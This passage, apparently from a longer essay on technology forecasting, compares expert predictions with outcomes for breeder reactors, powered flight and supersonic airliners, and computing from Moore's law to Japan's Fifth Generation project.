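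The principle also worked almost at once. In December 1951 an experimental breeder in Idaho lit four light bulbs, the first electricity from any nuclear reactor, and in June 1953 the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that the reactor had bred plutonium. Experts who forecast breeders in the 1960s therefore knew that the physics worked, unlike fusion researchers, and were predicting that power companies would buy the reactors.

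### What officials expected and what they got

*Fast Breeder Reactor Programs* (Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues, 2010), a history by members and associates of an independent panel of arms-control experts, collects the official forecasts. It is also the source for all the outcomes except the last, which The Ecologist reported.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| France, 1976: 540 commercial breeders worldwide by 2000 | None of the size France planned was running in 2000 |
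| Britain, 1968: at least 15 gigawatts of breeders by 1986 | One prototype of 0.25 gigawatts, closed in 1994 |
| United States, 1969: commercial introduction in 1984 | Congress cancelled the demonstration reactor in 1983 |
| Japan, 1956: commercial use in the 1970s | Target moved to 2050 by 2006; government gave up restarting its prototype in 2016 |

André Giraud, then head of France's atomic energy commission, made the French forecast and also projected 2,766 large breeders by 2025. Japan's target date slipped by 80 years over a 50-year period. In 1971, Britain's Atomic Energy Authority still planned to start its first commercial breeder in 1974, although the prototype meant to prove the design had not yet run.

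### Why nobody needed 540 breeders

The case for the breeder depended on a series of assumptions, most of which proved wrong. Nuclear power grew far more slowly than planners had expected. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected about 2,000 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity for 2008, which would have produced about four times as much electricity as the country used that year. Actual capacity was about 100 gigawatts. Meanwhile prospectors found much more uranium. The price of uranium rose from $6 to $40 a pound between 1973 and 1976, while France was deciding to build its large breeder, Superphénix, but had fallen to about $15 by the time the reactor was running.

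Even expensive uranium would not easily have made the breeder competitive, because fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity. Cochran and colleagues calculate that uranium at $130 a kilogram, well above its usual price, adds only about 0.3 cents to a kilowatt-hour, or 5% of the cost of power from a new ordinary reactor. Demonstration breeders typically cost more than twice as much to build per kilowatt of capacity as ordinary reactors. Few people thought mass production could cut the difference below 25%, and even at 25% the extra construction cost would have added about 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, four times what the uranium cost. On those figures, power from a breeder would have cost more than power from an ordinary reactor even if the breeder's fuel were free.

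Breeders were also unreliable. France's Superphénix, which started up in 1985, had a major sodium leak, contaminated sodium, a collapsed turbine-hall roof and a long series of legal and political disputes. Over its life it generated less than 7% of the electricity it could have produced at full power. A sodium fire stopped Japan's prototype, Monju, in 1995, a year after it first ran, and leaks in the steam generators kept Britain's prototype at low power for its first two years. But a small American breeder ran for three decades, and Superphénix's predecessor, Phénix, had a remarkable record until the end of the 1980s.

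Gennadi Pshakin, who wrote the history's chapter on Russia, disagrees with its pessimistic view of the future of breeders. A large and lasting rise in uranium prices could still change the economics. But the forecasts for 2000 could have come true only if that rise had happened decades ago.

Some people saw the practical problems early. In 1953 British engineers who had spent two years designing a full-scale breeder power station reported that it seemed unrealistic at first sight, and that "on closer examination it appears fantastic". Admiral Hyman Rickover abandoned sodium-cooled reactors for American submarines in 1956 because they were "expensive to build, complex to operate" and slow to repair. In 1974 Eric Carpenter, a physicist at Britain's electricity-generating board, warned that unreliability could easily outweigh the savings from a rapid switch to breeders. Those savings would be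 at most 5% of spending on the nuclear system, and only if breeders cost no more to build than ordinary reactors.

These doubters had designed, operated or expected to buy such reactors. The most confident forecasts came from the agencies developing the reactors. If polled around 1970, breeder specialists would probably have agreed almost unanimously on where the technology was heading, but the electricity companies would decide whether the forecast came true, and they viewed the costs differently.

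### Breeders in 2026

Breeder reactors survive where governments still worry about running short of uranium. Russia has operated a 600-megawatt fast reactor since 1980 and a larger one since the mid-2010s. China has been building two. India's small test breeder, which dates from 1985, now supplies heat to a pilot hydrogen plant, according to The Week's *India advances clean energy push with world's first nuclear-powered hydrogen production facility* (2026).

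India also shows how slowly the larger reactors arrive. Construction of its 500-megawatt prototype began in 2004 (Basu, 2026, *India's nuclear journey*), and Cochran and colleagues listed its starting date as 2010, with a question mark. Engineers in Idaho had a reactor producing its own fuel in 1953, but in April 2026 *While the World Watched Iran, India Quietly Made a Nuclear Breakthrough* (Pereira, 2026) hailed such a reactor as something "long considered almost impossible to pull off". The difficulty has been making breeder reactors cheap and reliable enough for other countries to want one.

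### Not yet, and not wanted

Fusion power has not yet arrived. Physicists have demonstrated ignition, but nobody has built a power station. The breeder reactor has arrived if a demonstration is enough, but so far it has not come into wide use. Scoring both as misses for 2000 would be right about the dates but would hide the different reasons. Fusion researchers have yet to solve the engineering, while breeder engineers solved enough of it to generate power for decades but found few customers.

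Fusion may still have to compete on cost, which the breeder failed to do. ERDA's plan listed an inexhaustible supply of almost free fuel first among fusion's advantages, and this was also the main argument for the breeder. Fusion has other advantages, including less long-lived waste and no risk of a runaway chain reaction, and some buyers may pay extra for those. But a fusion plant will be complicated and expensive to build, and its owners will have to compete with power stations whose fuel is already cheap or, for solar and wind, free.

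## Powered flight and the supersonic airliner

Around 1900 many eminent scientists doubted that people would ever fly in powered machines, and in December 1903 the Wright brothers flew one. In the 1960s governments, manufacturers and airlines broadly agreed that long-distance passengers would soon travel faster than sound, yet no airline has offered such a flight since 2003. If expert agreement is a useful sign, technologies should arrive more often with it than without it, but in these two cases only the technology that experts doubted has lasted.

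### What the doubters denied

The most famous denial is attributed to Lord Kelvin, a leading British physicist, but he may never have made it. Lists such as Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* include his supposed 1895 declaration that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible, but give no source. On 8 December 1896 he did decline to join the Aeronautical Society, in a letter that Pritchard prints in full in *Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell, Honorary Fellow* (1956). Kelvin wrote that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning" and expected nothing good from the trials he had heard of, but he gave no argument for his disbelief.

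He went further in a newspaper interview in April 1902: "No balloon and no aeroplane will ever be practically successful." So the doubtful quotation is not far from his real opinion. But in the interview he denied that flying machines would be useful, which is a weaker claim than saying nobody could build one.

In September 1901 Simon Newcomb, one of America's best-known astronomers, published *Is the Airship Coming?* He declined to give a yes or no answer, because people had ridiculed earlier philosophers for calling things impossible. But he thought that carrying even one man would take "some new metal or some new force", and that the first successful flyer would be built by a watchmaker and lift nothing heavier than an insect.

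Newcomb hardened his position in a magazine article of October 1903 and again in his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). In the book, he considered it demonstrated, as completely as any physical fact could be, that "no possible combination of known substances", machinery and forces could make a practicable machine for flying long distances. He allowed that a new discovery, such as a material a hundred times as strong as steel, might change this. But no such discovery was needed, and by the time the book appeared, the Wrights had flown 24 miles in a machine of wood, cloth and wire.

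Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, built a full-sized flying machine with government money. On 7 October 1903 it fell into the Potomac with his assistant Charles Manly aboard. Two days later, the New York Times editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* (1903) compared invention with evolution. It suggested that if nature needed a thousand years to make a good flyer of a bird with rudimentary wings, and ten thousand for a bird with none, then mathematicians and mechanics might build a working flying machine in one to ten million years. The anonymous journalist was mostly making fun of Langley, though people now quote the figure as a forecast. On the day the editorial appeared, Orville Wright noted in his diary that he and Wilbur had begun assembling their machine, which flew 69 days later.

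### What the builders thought

Wilbur Wright is another commonly cited example. Accepting a medal in Paris in November 1908, he confessed that he had told Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. According to Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, which dates the speech, he added that he had refrained from all prediction since.

Other versions differ. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes Wilbur as recalling a prediction that men would sometime fly, but not "within our lifetime". Orville remembered him saying "not within a thousand years". All of these are recollections, but in both of Wilbur's own versions he was pessimistic about when people would fly and still agreed that they eventually would.

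Wilbur was discouraged because the brothers' 1901 glider had produced much less lift than they had calculated. They went home almost ready to give up, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. A year earlier he had told his father that he believed flight was possible, and he later returned to making predictions. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, from January 1908, he stood by his forecast that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently, and mocked three enthusiasts who had predicted that somebody in France would surpass the brothers' feats within three months. That month the French aviator Henri Farman flew a circuit of more than a kilometre.

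Most others working on flight agreed on where it was heading. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who made the first well-documented series of glides, wrote in 1889 that continued research might bring the first human flight ever nearer. Octave Chanute, an American engineer who collected and published results from across the field, described a successful machine in 1894 as "only dimly foreseen and nevertheless thought to be possible". Langley was the most confident. After his unmanned steam-powered models flew in 1896, he wrote in an essay reprinted in Library of America's *Into the Blue* (2013) that he had completed "the demonstration of the practicability of mechanical flight", and that others could now develop it commercially.

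The novelist H. G. Wells described expert opinion on flight much as a good survey might have. In *Anticipations* (1901), he wrote that few people who knew the work of Langley, Lilienthal, Chanute and two other experimenters would doubt that an aeroplane would fly and land safely long before 2000, "and very probably before 1950".

Opinion among scientists and engineers in general was much less favourable. Langley's assistant Manly recalled that even the most progressive men of science had ridiculed mechanical flight. In testimony from a 1909 lawsuit, excerpted in Smithsonian Education's *The Flight Forebears*, Wilbur said that people had used human flight as "the standard of impossibility". Both men had reason to exaggerate the scepticism, since it made their own side's work look better. But George Melville, the US Navy's chief engineer, wrote in December 1901 that there was no basis for the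 "ardent hopes" of flying machines in commerce or war.

The result of a survey in 1901 would therefore have depended on whom the organisers asked. A panel of distinguished physicists and naval engineers might well have answered "never", while Chanute's correspondents would have said "yes, but not soon". The correspondents were right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who thought flight impossible was unlikely to spend years building gliders. People who build a technology usually believe in it, even if it later fails, and many of the breeder reactor's developers were just as confident.

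### What the doubters missed

Newcomb's main argument was geometrical. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice the weight. He inferred that small machines would fly first and that a machine large enough to carry a man might never fly.

The arithmetic is right, but lift depends on more than wing area:

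$$L = k\,S\,V^2\,C_L$$

$L$ is the lift, $S$ the wing area, $V$ the speed through the air and $C_L$ a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. The constant $k$ converts these into a force. In level flight the lift equals the weight. If the weight goes up eightfold and the area fourfold, $V^2$ has to double, so the larger machine must fly about 41% faster. With the same ratio of lift to drag, it also needs about 41% more engine power per kilogram, which requires a better engine but no new force of nature.

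In *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, Newcomb calculated that a plane ten feet square could bear a man if it moved at a few hundred feet a second. He then asked how the man would stop, since "once he stops he falls a dead mass". Pilots solve this by descending almost to the ground before losing the last of their speed. The Wrights practised this kind of landing in hundreds of glides before they fitted an engine.

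Engines were also improving faster than Newcomb allowed for. He asked whether a machine moved by "electricity or steam" could fly, but the Wrights used petrol. Their engine weighed about 180 pounds and gave about 12 horsepower. That was more than Chanute's rule of thumb required, which was one horsepower for every hundred pounds of machine, since their aircraft weighed about 750 pounds with the pilot. Alberto Santos-Dumont had already won a prize in Paris in 1901 by flying an airship with a petrol engine three and a half miles out and back in half an hour, as Chanute recounts in a paper reproduced by Today in Science History.

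Joseph Le Conte, a professor of natural history, had made a similar mistake in 1888. He argued that no flying animal weighs much more than 50 pounds, and he assumed that no engine people could build would match the efficiency of an animal's muscles. He concluded that a machine weighing 300 pounds or more could never fly.

But power alone was not enough. Langley's engine was far lighter for its power than the Wrights', yet his machine crashed twice. In a Chicago lecture in September 1901, the month of Newcomb's first article, Wilbur told engineers that people already knew how to build good enough wings and engines. He argued, in a passage quoted in *The Wright Brothers*, that the unsolved problem was the "inability to balance and steer". He and Orville solved it by twisting the wings to control roll and linking that movement to a rudder.

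They also needed better data. The lift formula they had inherited used an eighteenth-century value of about 0.005 for $k$. After the disappointing summer of 1901 they built a small wind tunnel, tested some 200 wing shapes and compared the results with their glider's performance. The right value was about 0.0033, so the old one overstated lift by roughly half. Their 1902 glider flew as they had calculated. Chanute had seen earlier how much a demonstration could change opinions within the field. According to *Chanute Experiments*, he spent years dropping models from a rooftop with bricks in place of passengers, and dared to try full-sized gliders only after Lilienthal showed that people could fly them.

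### How much the anecdotes prove

These quotations, often cited as evidence that experts are poor judges of what is possible, show that a distinguished scientist can be certain and wrong, but not how often this happens, because the people who compile such lists look for mistakes. Suppose scientists have made 10,000 confident denials. A compiler would have 100 mistakes to choose from if 1% were wrong and 5,000 if half were, and a list of five would look the same in either case.

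People forget the denials that proved correct, and Newcomb's article contains one. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. Newcomb sided with the scientists who called this absurd, and compared it to trying to make high tide in New York harbour with explosives. He was right, and the regional weather control that RAND's panel expected by 1990 has still not arrived.

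Newcomb's other forecast was also fairly accurate. He thought that people hoping to travel by air with existing knowledge should look to a light-framed airship at least 800 feet long and faster than any ocean liner. The German airship *Hindenburg*, which carried passengers across the Atlantic from 1936, was 804 feet long. Newcomb had also warned that such a ship might not compete commercially, and after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, nobody ran another service like it.

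Still, his reputation did some harm. *They Wouldn't Believe* blames scientists of his standing for the disbelief that met early reports of the Wrights' flights. In October 1905 a US Army board refused to consider the brothers' offer until somebody produced a machine that could carry an operator in level flight, although the Wrights had been flying one for almost two years.

The pioneers of flight were right to agree that a machine would fly, but they underestimated how people would use it. Two weeks after the first flights, Chanute told American scientists that flying machines were "not to be thought of as commercial carriers", partly for the geometrical reason Newcomb had given. In about 1908, Orville Wright called a flight across the Atlantic "out of the question", but two British airmen made one nonstop in 1919.

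### The airliner that everyone expected

By the middle of the century aviation experts had learned to expect more. In 1919 Albert Read, a US Navy officer who had just led the first transatlantic flight, which made several stops, predicted that aeroplanes would soon circle the world at 60,000 feet and 1,000 miles an hour. The New York Times objected that the propellers would be turning in a near-vacuum. Propellers did prove useless at that height and speed, but jet engines worked. In January 1958 the aircraft designer Igor Sikorsky, also quoted in Great Aviation Quotes, expected the speed record of about 2,000 miles an hour to double "by 1960 or so". The American X-15 rocket plane passed 4,000 miles an hour in 1961.

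In the 1960s, supersonic airliners seemed bound to arrive. Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to build Concorde together, and its makers predicted a market for about 350. In June 1963 Pan American, then the leading international airline, took options to buy it, and within days President Kennedy announced an American rival. The Federal Aviation Agency, which ran the American programme, expected airlines to buy about 500 American supersonic airliners by 1990. Boeing won the contract with a design for 250 to 300 passengers at 1,800 miles an hour, and hoped to have it certified by 1974. By late 1969, 26 airlines had reserved 122 of the Boeing aircraft.

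These reservations are weaker evidence of agreement than their number makes them seem. An option committed an airline to little, and no international carrier wanted to be the only one without supersonic aircraft if these succeeded. One airline's decision therefore pushed the rest to follow, whatever they thought of the economics. Boeing itself expected passengers to leave its 747, the large subsonic jet it was developing at the same time, for supersonic airliners. Its designers therefore put the cockpit above the main deck so that the 747 could carry freight loaded through the nose.

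Some experts dissented. Bo Lundberg, who directed Sweden's aeronautical research institute, campaigned through the 1960s against the noise that supersonic airliners would make. In 1969 the physicist Richard Garwin chaired a review for the White House that recommended ending government support. In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted to end funding, and Boeing abandoned its supersonic airliner before finishing a prototype.

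Concorde entered service in January 1976. Twenty were built, including prototypes, but only fourteen carried paying passengers, seven each for British Airways and Air France. A crash near Paris in 2000 killed 113 people, and both airlines retired the fleet in 2003. The Soviet Tu-144 had carried passengers for only seven months.

### Why airlines bought so few

Air behaves differently above the speed of sound. Below it, pressure waves run ahead of an aircraft and the air starts to move aside before the aircraft arrives. Above it, the aircraft outruns those waves, the air piles up into shock waves, and making them takes energy. Engineers measure the cost with the ratio of lift to drag. In level flight, lift equals weight, so

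$$\text{drag} = \frac{\text{weight}}{\text{lift-to-drag ratio}}$$

Concorde's lift-to-drag ratio was about 7 at cruising speed, compared with about 17 for an early 747. It was also heavier per seat. At full take-off weight, Concorde weighed 185 tonnes and carried 100 seats, or 1.85 tonnes a seat, while an early 747 weighed about 0.9 tonnes a seat. Dividing each weight per seat by the lift-to-drag ratio gives Concorde roughly five times as much drag per seat. Its engines were unusually efficient at twice the speed of sound, which partly offset the extra drag, but it still burned about three times as much fuel per seat.

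The shock waves also reach the ground, where people hear them as a sonic boom. An aircraft makes the boom for as long as it flies faster than sound, so people would hear a supersonic airliner crossing a continent along a strip some fifty miles wide. In 1964 the FAA tested public tolerance of the noise by having military jets make 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months. At the end, about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with it. In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States, and many other countries had similar rules.

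Because of its sonic boom, Concorde could fly supersonically only over the sea, and it could not carry enough fuel to cross the Pacific without stopping. The routes from London and Paris to New York suited it well, but few other routes did.

The 747, which entered service in 1970, made subsonic travel cheaper by carrying more than three times as many people as Concorde. Airlines found that far more customers wanted a lower fare than a shorter flight. Boeing had expected to sell about 400 747s before supersonic airliners replaced them, but it eventually built 1,574.

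Pan American and TWA gave up their options on Concorde in January 1973, nine months before the oil crisis that its defenders often blame for its commercial failure. The crisis certainly hurt Concorde, which burned a lot of fuel, because the price of oil roughly quadrupled.

### The speed trend that stopped

Passengers had been travelling faster in almost every generation since the first railways, so it was natural to expect this to continue.

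| Airliner | Entered service | Cruising speed (miles per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas DC-3 | 1936 | about 190 |
| Boeing 707 | 1958 | about 570 |
| Concorde | 1976 | about 1,350 |
| Boeing 787 | 2011 | about 560 |

Airliner speeds tripled in the 22 years between the DC-3 and the 707. Somebody who extended that trend from 1958 would have predicted about 1,400 miles an hour for 1976, very close to Concorde's speed. Extending it to 2026 gives about 17,000 miles an hour, almost fast enough to stay in orbit. For a while, the trend was a good forecast of what engineers could build, but as soon as speed became expensive, it failed as a forecast of what passengers would fly in.

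Demand for faster airliners was likely to weaken because each doubling of speed saves only half as much time as the one before. On a 3,500-mile journey, going from the DC-3's speed to the 707's saves about 12 hours. Reaching Concorde's speed saves another three and a half, and doubling Concorde's speed would save little more than one. Until the 707, higher speed had also helped to lower fares by letting each aircraft make more trips. Beyond the speed of sound, the cost of the extra fuel outweighed that benefit.

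In the late 1990s, a return ticket on Concorde between London and New York cost about $8,000, more than thirty times the cheapest fare. Someone who would otherwise have flown in the cheapest seat paid about $1,100 extra for each hour saved. The extra cost was much smaller for people who would otherwise have flown first class, but there were too few of them to fill hundreds of aircraft. Computers, by contrast, kept improving for decades because buyers kept finding uses for the improvements, which kept getting cheaper.

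### Wrong, or early?

Several companies have tried to revive the supersonic airliner. Aerion, which planned a supersonic business jet, closed in 2021 despite reported orders worth more than $11 billion. Boom Supersonic, an American start-up, is developing Overture, an airliner for 60 to 80 passengers that is meant to fly at 1.7 times the speed of sound. United Airlines, American Airlines and Japan Airlines have placed orders or options. Boom first aimed to carry passengers in 2023 and later moved the date to around the end of the decade. Its small test aircraft broke the sound barrier in January 2025, but as of December 2026 Boom has not flown a full-sized Overture.

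The noise problem looks easier to solve than it did. NASA's experimental X-59, which first flew in October 2025, has a long, thin shape that should keep the shock waves from merging into a loud boom. The company Boom plans to fly over land at up to about 1.3 times the speed of sound, high enough for the atmosphere to bend the sonic boom upwards before it reaches the ground. This depends on the weather and gives up much of the speed. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal its ban on supersonic flight over land and set noise limits instead. Other countries make their own rules, so a change in American law opens only some of the routes.

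Drag is harder to overcome. Engines and materials have improved since the 1960s, but the makers of subsonic airliners use the same improvements, so a supersonic seat will probably still cost much more to fly than a subsonic one. If Overture succeeds, it will be as a small aircraft for people who pay business-class fares.

Experts in the 1960s were right that airlines would carry passengers faster than sound, and two airlines did so for 27 years. But the experts had also agreed that supersonic airliners would take over long-distance travel, and that prediction was wrong, not just early. The FAA had expected 500 of the aircraft by 1990, and even a successful Overture would leave most passengers on subsonic jets. Like the breeder reactor, the supersonic airliner worked but was not widely adopted. The engineers were right about the technology, which they understood best, but the Oklahoma City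 tests had already shown in 1964, before most airlines placed their reservations, that people on the ground might not accept supersonic flights.

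## Computing

Computing offers the strongest evidence for trusting experts who agree on where a technology is heading. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in computing and communication came true, a far higher share than in any other field. But some of the field's best engineers spent years on machines that never reached the market or hardly anybody bought.

### From falling costs to new uses

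A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors (tiny electrical switches) and other components. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, worked out how many components a manufacturer should put on a chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding more spreads the cost of the silicon over more components, but also makes the chip more likely to have a flaw that ruins it. Moore put the cheapest number at 50 in 1965. It had been doubling every year, and he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

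Moore also expected the cost of a component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970, when the most economical chips would have about 1,000 components. Such a chip would have twenty times as many components as its 1965 equivalent, for about twice the price. He inferred that chips would lead to home computers, automatic controls for cars and "personal portable communications equipment", all of which arrived.

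The step from cost to use needs only simple arithmetic. If the cost of a component halves every $T$ years, the wait until a product becomes affordable is

$$t = T \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{cost today}}{\text{cost needed}}\right)$$

Suppose a home computer needs a million components and households will pay $100 for them. Each component must then cost a hundredth of a cent. If a component costs 10 cents today, its cost must fall a thousandfold. That takes about ten halvings, or 20 years if the halving time $T$ is two years. A forecaster who underestimated the number of components by a factor of four would be off by only two halvings, or four years. When costs fall this steadily, a large mistake about what a machine requires causes only a small mistake about its date. Nobody was selling fusion power, so its forecasters had no such price series.

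Transistor prices did fall at roughly this pace. According to the Sun Journal, the average transistor cost $5.52 in 1954 and a billionth of a dollar in 2004. That is about 32 halvings in 50 years, or one every year and a half.

### Several laws under one name

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, examined why the number of components on a chip had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20, finer lines for a factor of 32, and designs that wasted less of the surface for the remaining factor of about 100. Designers were running out of space to save, so he expected the doubling to slow to once every two years by the end of the decade.

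In a history of the forecast, Mollick (2006) found that this reasoning relied on a new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, which left almost no unused space. The device failed because natural background radiation disturbed it. The slowdown therefore came almost at once, and chips had fewer components than Moore had forecast, but he was right about the pace of one doubling every two years. The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble* reports that an Intel processor had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and another had more than 5 billion in 2014, about 21 doublings in 43 years.

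People use "Moore's law" for both of Moore's rates and for a popular version in which performance doubles every 18 months. In ten years, doubling every year multiplies a number by about 1,000, doubling every 18 months by about 100, and doubling every two years by 32. Mollick argues that the law looks so accurate partly because people replaced each version as it stopped fitting. Extending the 1965 rate of doubling every year to 1985 gives 67 million components on a chip, but the largest memory chips of the mid-1980s had about two million. Moore had predicted that rate for only ten years, so the gap doesn't count against him, but the direction was much more reliable than the rate.

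### Were the experts right, or the graph?

Albright credits the success of the computing forecasts to existing trends. He adds that falling costs can sustain themselves, because cheaper parts make experiments cheaper and let more people contribute. If he is right, anyone could have done as well as a panel of experts by extending the trend. One way to check is to look at cases where the experts predicted a departure from it.

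In the 1970s, extending the trend in chip improvement would have given a better forecast than experts' predictions of a plateau. The computer designer Gordon Bell told an audience in 1972 that chips would improve for six more years and then level off. In *The Folly of Prediction*, a talk from the late 1990s, he explains that products took about three years to develop and engineers could see only two generations ahead, so they tended to expect progress to end in about six years. Physicists also warned in the 1970s that silicon was close to a plateau. Some firms developed expensive replacements for photolithography, the use of light to print circuits, because they expected it to be useless by the mid-1980s, but chipmakers still use it.

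Around 2000, the experts did better. According to the software engineer Dan Luu, chip engineers widely expected that smaller transistors would soon stop making processors faster at the old rate, and lecturers were already teaching this to undergraduates. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from the past trend and expected progress to accelerate. Luu found that only 7% of a much-cited list of Kurzweil's predictions had come true, and he blames Kurzweil's habit of assuming exponential growth in almost every field. Kurzweil has claimed an accuracy of 86%, so the result depends heavily on who does the scoring, but life expectancy, for one, has not followed his projection.

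Even within computing, the result depends on which points the forecaster draws the trend line through. Bell notes that a computer of 1949 carried out 700 instructions a second and one of 1951 carried out 50,000. If he starts the line in 1949, he gets growth of 20% to 40% a year, depending on which later point he runs it through. Over thirty years, the lower rate multiplies speed by about 240 and the higher by about 24,000.

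A forecaster also had to pick the right field. According to Kay, electronics was the only one in which extending the trends of 1966 would have predicted too little change. The figures alone did not show that the chip trend would last and the airliner trend would not. But Moore had a reason to expect the chip trend to last. He argued that no law of nature limited the share of working chips in the way thermodynamics limits many chemical reactions, and that "only the engineering effort is needed". His expert judgement was correct. The forecasting success in computing therefore seems to have come from a measured trend and a good reason to expect it to continue, with little sign that agreement among experts added much.

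### How the industry kept to the forecast

Moore's first forecast was a fair test because nobody was trying to make it come true. He told Mollick that he didn't think anyone was planning a business around his figures even in 1975. That changed during the 1980s, after Japanese companies entered the memory chip market.

Mollick describes how most American manufacturers ran late with the 64K generation of memory chips because they tried out advanced techniques they would need for the next one. Japanese manufacturers improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. A few years before, the American delays would have held up the whole generation. This time, American companies lost their customers, and by 1983 Japanese companies had three quarters of the world market. From then on, a company that fell behind the usual pace could expect rivals to take its sales.

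Speed also required cooperation, because a new generation of chips needs new printing machines, purer materials and better design software, usually from different companies, and each is of little use until the others are ready. In the 1990s the American chip industry drew up a shared schedule, and in 1998 companies from other countries joined to produce the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Suppliers could use it to see when customers would want a machine with a given precision, and customers could be confident that somebody was building one. Luu recalls that chipmakers raced to beat the roadmap and for a while consistently did. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* argues that nothing about Moore's law was inevitable, and calls it a "self-fulfilling prophecy" that companies kept going for fear of falling behind.

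The roadmap ended when shrinking transistors became too expensive. MIT Technology Review reported that in the final edition, dated 2015, the organisers expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2021 because going further would be uneconomical. They still insisted that Moore's law would continue for some time, according to HPCwire. The roadmap also had few companies left to coordinate. SemiWiki, a trade website, counted 19 companies developing the most advanced chip factories in 2001 but only four in 2016, and those four shared little about their plans. Manufacturers have since packed transistors more densely, partly by changing their shape, but each generation costs more to develop.

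This history makes computing a poor guide to fields where nobody has to keep to a schedule. Governments also set dates for the breeder reactor, but electricity companies lost nothing by ignoring them. Chipmakers lost sales if they were late, and sales of each generation of chips paid for the next. Part of computing's 80% success rate therefore reflects how the industry was organised, and doesn't carry over to a technology with one government customer and no product to sell for thirty years.

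### The superconducting computer

A superconductor carries current without resistance when it is cold enough, which for the metals discussed here means close to absolute zero. In 1962 the physicist Brian Josephson predicted how current would pass between two superconductors separated by a very thin insulating layer. This arrangement, called a Josephson junction, can work as an extremely fast switch that uses little power.

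IBM, then the world's largest computer maker, tried from 1964 to 1983 to build a computer out of these switches. It hoped to compute up to 100 times faster, according to *Cold numbers* (De Liso, Filatrella and colleagues, 2019). Silicon was improving quickly, but physicists expected it to reach its limits. *Cold numbers* calls this a "presumptive anomaly", in which engineers look to replace a technology that still works well because they expect it to fail later.

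Mody (2016) reports in *Between research and development* that in 1975 the IBM physicist Robert Keyes, later known as a sceptic of unconventional electronics, considered Josephson devices "the most likely candidate" for a much larger and faster computer. The National Security Agency, which wanted to break Soviet codes, paid about a quarter of the costs of IBM's Josephson project. AT&T and Sperry ran projects a tenth the size in case IBM succeeded. But agreement was never complete, because many senior people at IBM were undecided.

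By the early 1980s the project employed about 125 people and cost about $20 million a year. In 1980 an internal committee estimated that a Josephson chip might someday be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip that gave off the same heat. The committee also found that engineers had shrunk silicon circuits more than anyone had hoped without overheating them. By Mollick's figures, processor speeds rose about 30% a year, so a three- to sixfold lead equaled only four to seven years of ordinary progress.

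Twelve of the 15 members of a task force then voted to cancel the project. Joseph Logue, one of the other three, thought bad management might be the real problem and took over the project for two years to find out. IBM stopped it in 1983. Physics Today attributed the decision to rapid improvements in silicon and to engineers' trouble designing a cache, the small, fast memory that a processor uses most.

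Superconducting computers may still arrive. A later panel judged a newer kind of superconducting circuit viable and called government investment crucial, in a report published by NITRD, the US government's programme for computing research. Josephson junctions are also used in quantum computers, but the ordinary fast computer that IBM wanted has not yet arrived.

### Memories that lost to silicon

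In the 1970s many engineers thought that magnetic bubbles might replace every other kind of computer memory. Each bubble is a tiny magnetized spot in a thin film that stores one bit of data. A rotating magnetic field moves the bubbles along tracks to a sensor. Bubble memory had no moving parts, kept its data when the power was off, and was expected to hold about as much as a disk in the same space. Several large companies, including Texas Instruments and Intel, sold it.

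Bubble memory worked, but semiconductor chips were much faster and hard disks became much cheaper, which left few uses for something in between. By the late 1980s it was used mainly in places where vibration or dirt would ruin a disk. Flash memory, which is made of silicon, eventually provided what people had expected from bubble memory and is now in every smartphone.

A Delphi panel had made a similar mistake about an older device in 1969, when the US Naval Supply Command asked it to forecast computing over the next 15 years. Bell considers most of its predictions far off. The panel did foresee large memories of about four megabytes. Computers then stored data in magnetic cores, small rings threaded on wires, and it seemed likely that factories would still be making them at the end of the 1970s. But semiconductor memory replaced them within a few years. The panel also predicted that punched-card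 readers would reach 1,500 cards a minute in 1974, apparently unaware that faster ones were already on sale.

### The Picturephone

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, showed its Picturephone to the public at the 1964 World's Fair in New York and began commercial service in Pittsburgh in 1970. Its executives expected a million sets in use by 1980. The number stayed in the hundreds, and AT&T gave up the service during the 1970s.

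The picture worked well enough, but a set cost $160 a month, and subscribers could make video calls only to other subscribers. There were hardly any. Each video call also used about as much network capacity as a hundred ordinary calls, so AT&T could not easily cut the price to attract more people. Many customers were also unsure whether they wanted callers to see them.

In 1996 Bell bet a friend that videophones would be in wide use by 2001, although he expected to lose. Video calls became common only over the next two decades, once people had fast internet connections and owned phones and laptops with cameras. A video call then cost almost nothing extra, and nobody had to persuade friends to buy a special machine. AT&T correctly predicted that people would make video calls, but it was several decades early and wrong about the device.

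### The Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. These computers were meant to understand ordinary language and reason logically from large stores of facts, using many processors at once. The American and British governments took the plan seriously enough to start large programmes of their own. Japan's project cost about 54 billion yen, or roughly $400 million at the time.

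The project's researchers built working machines, but few outsiders used them. The machines were designed for one style of programming, based on logic, and ordinary processors improved so quickly that the special design offered little advantage. People also had to write down the facts and rules that the computers reasoned from, which was slow and left gaps. Bell says that in the period's other attempts, making many processors work together was harder than anyone had imagined.

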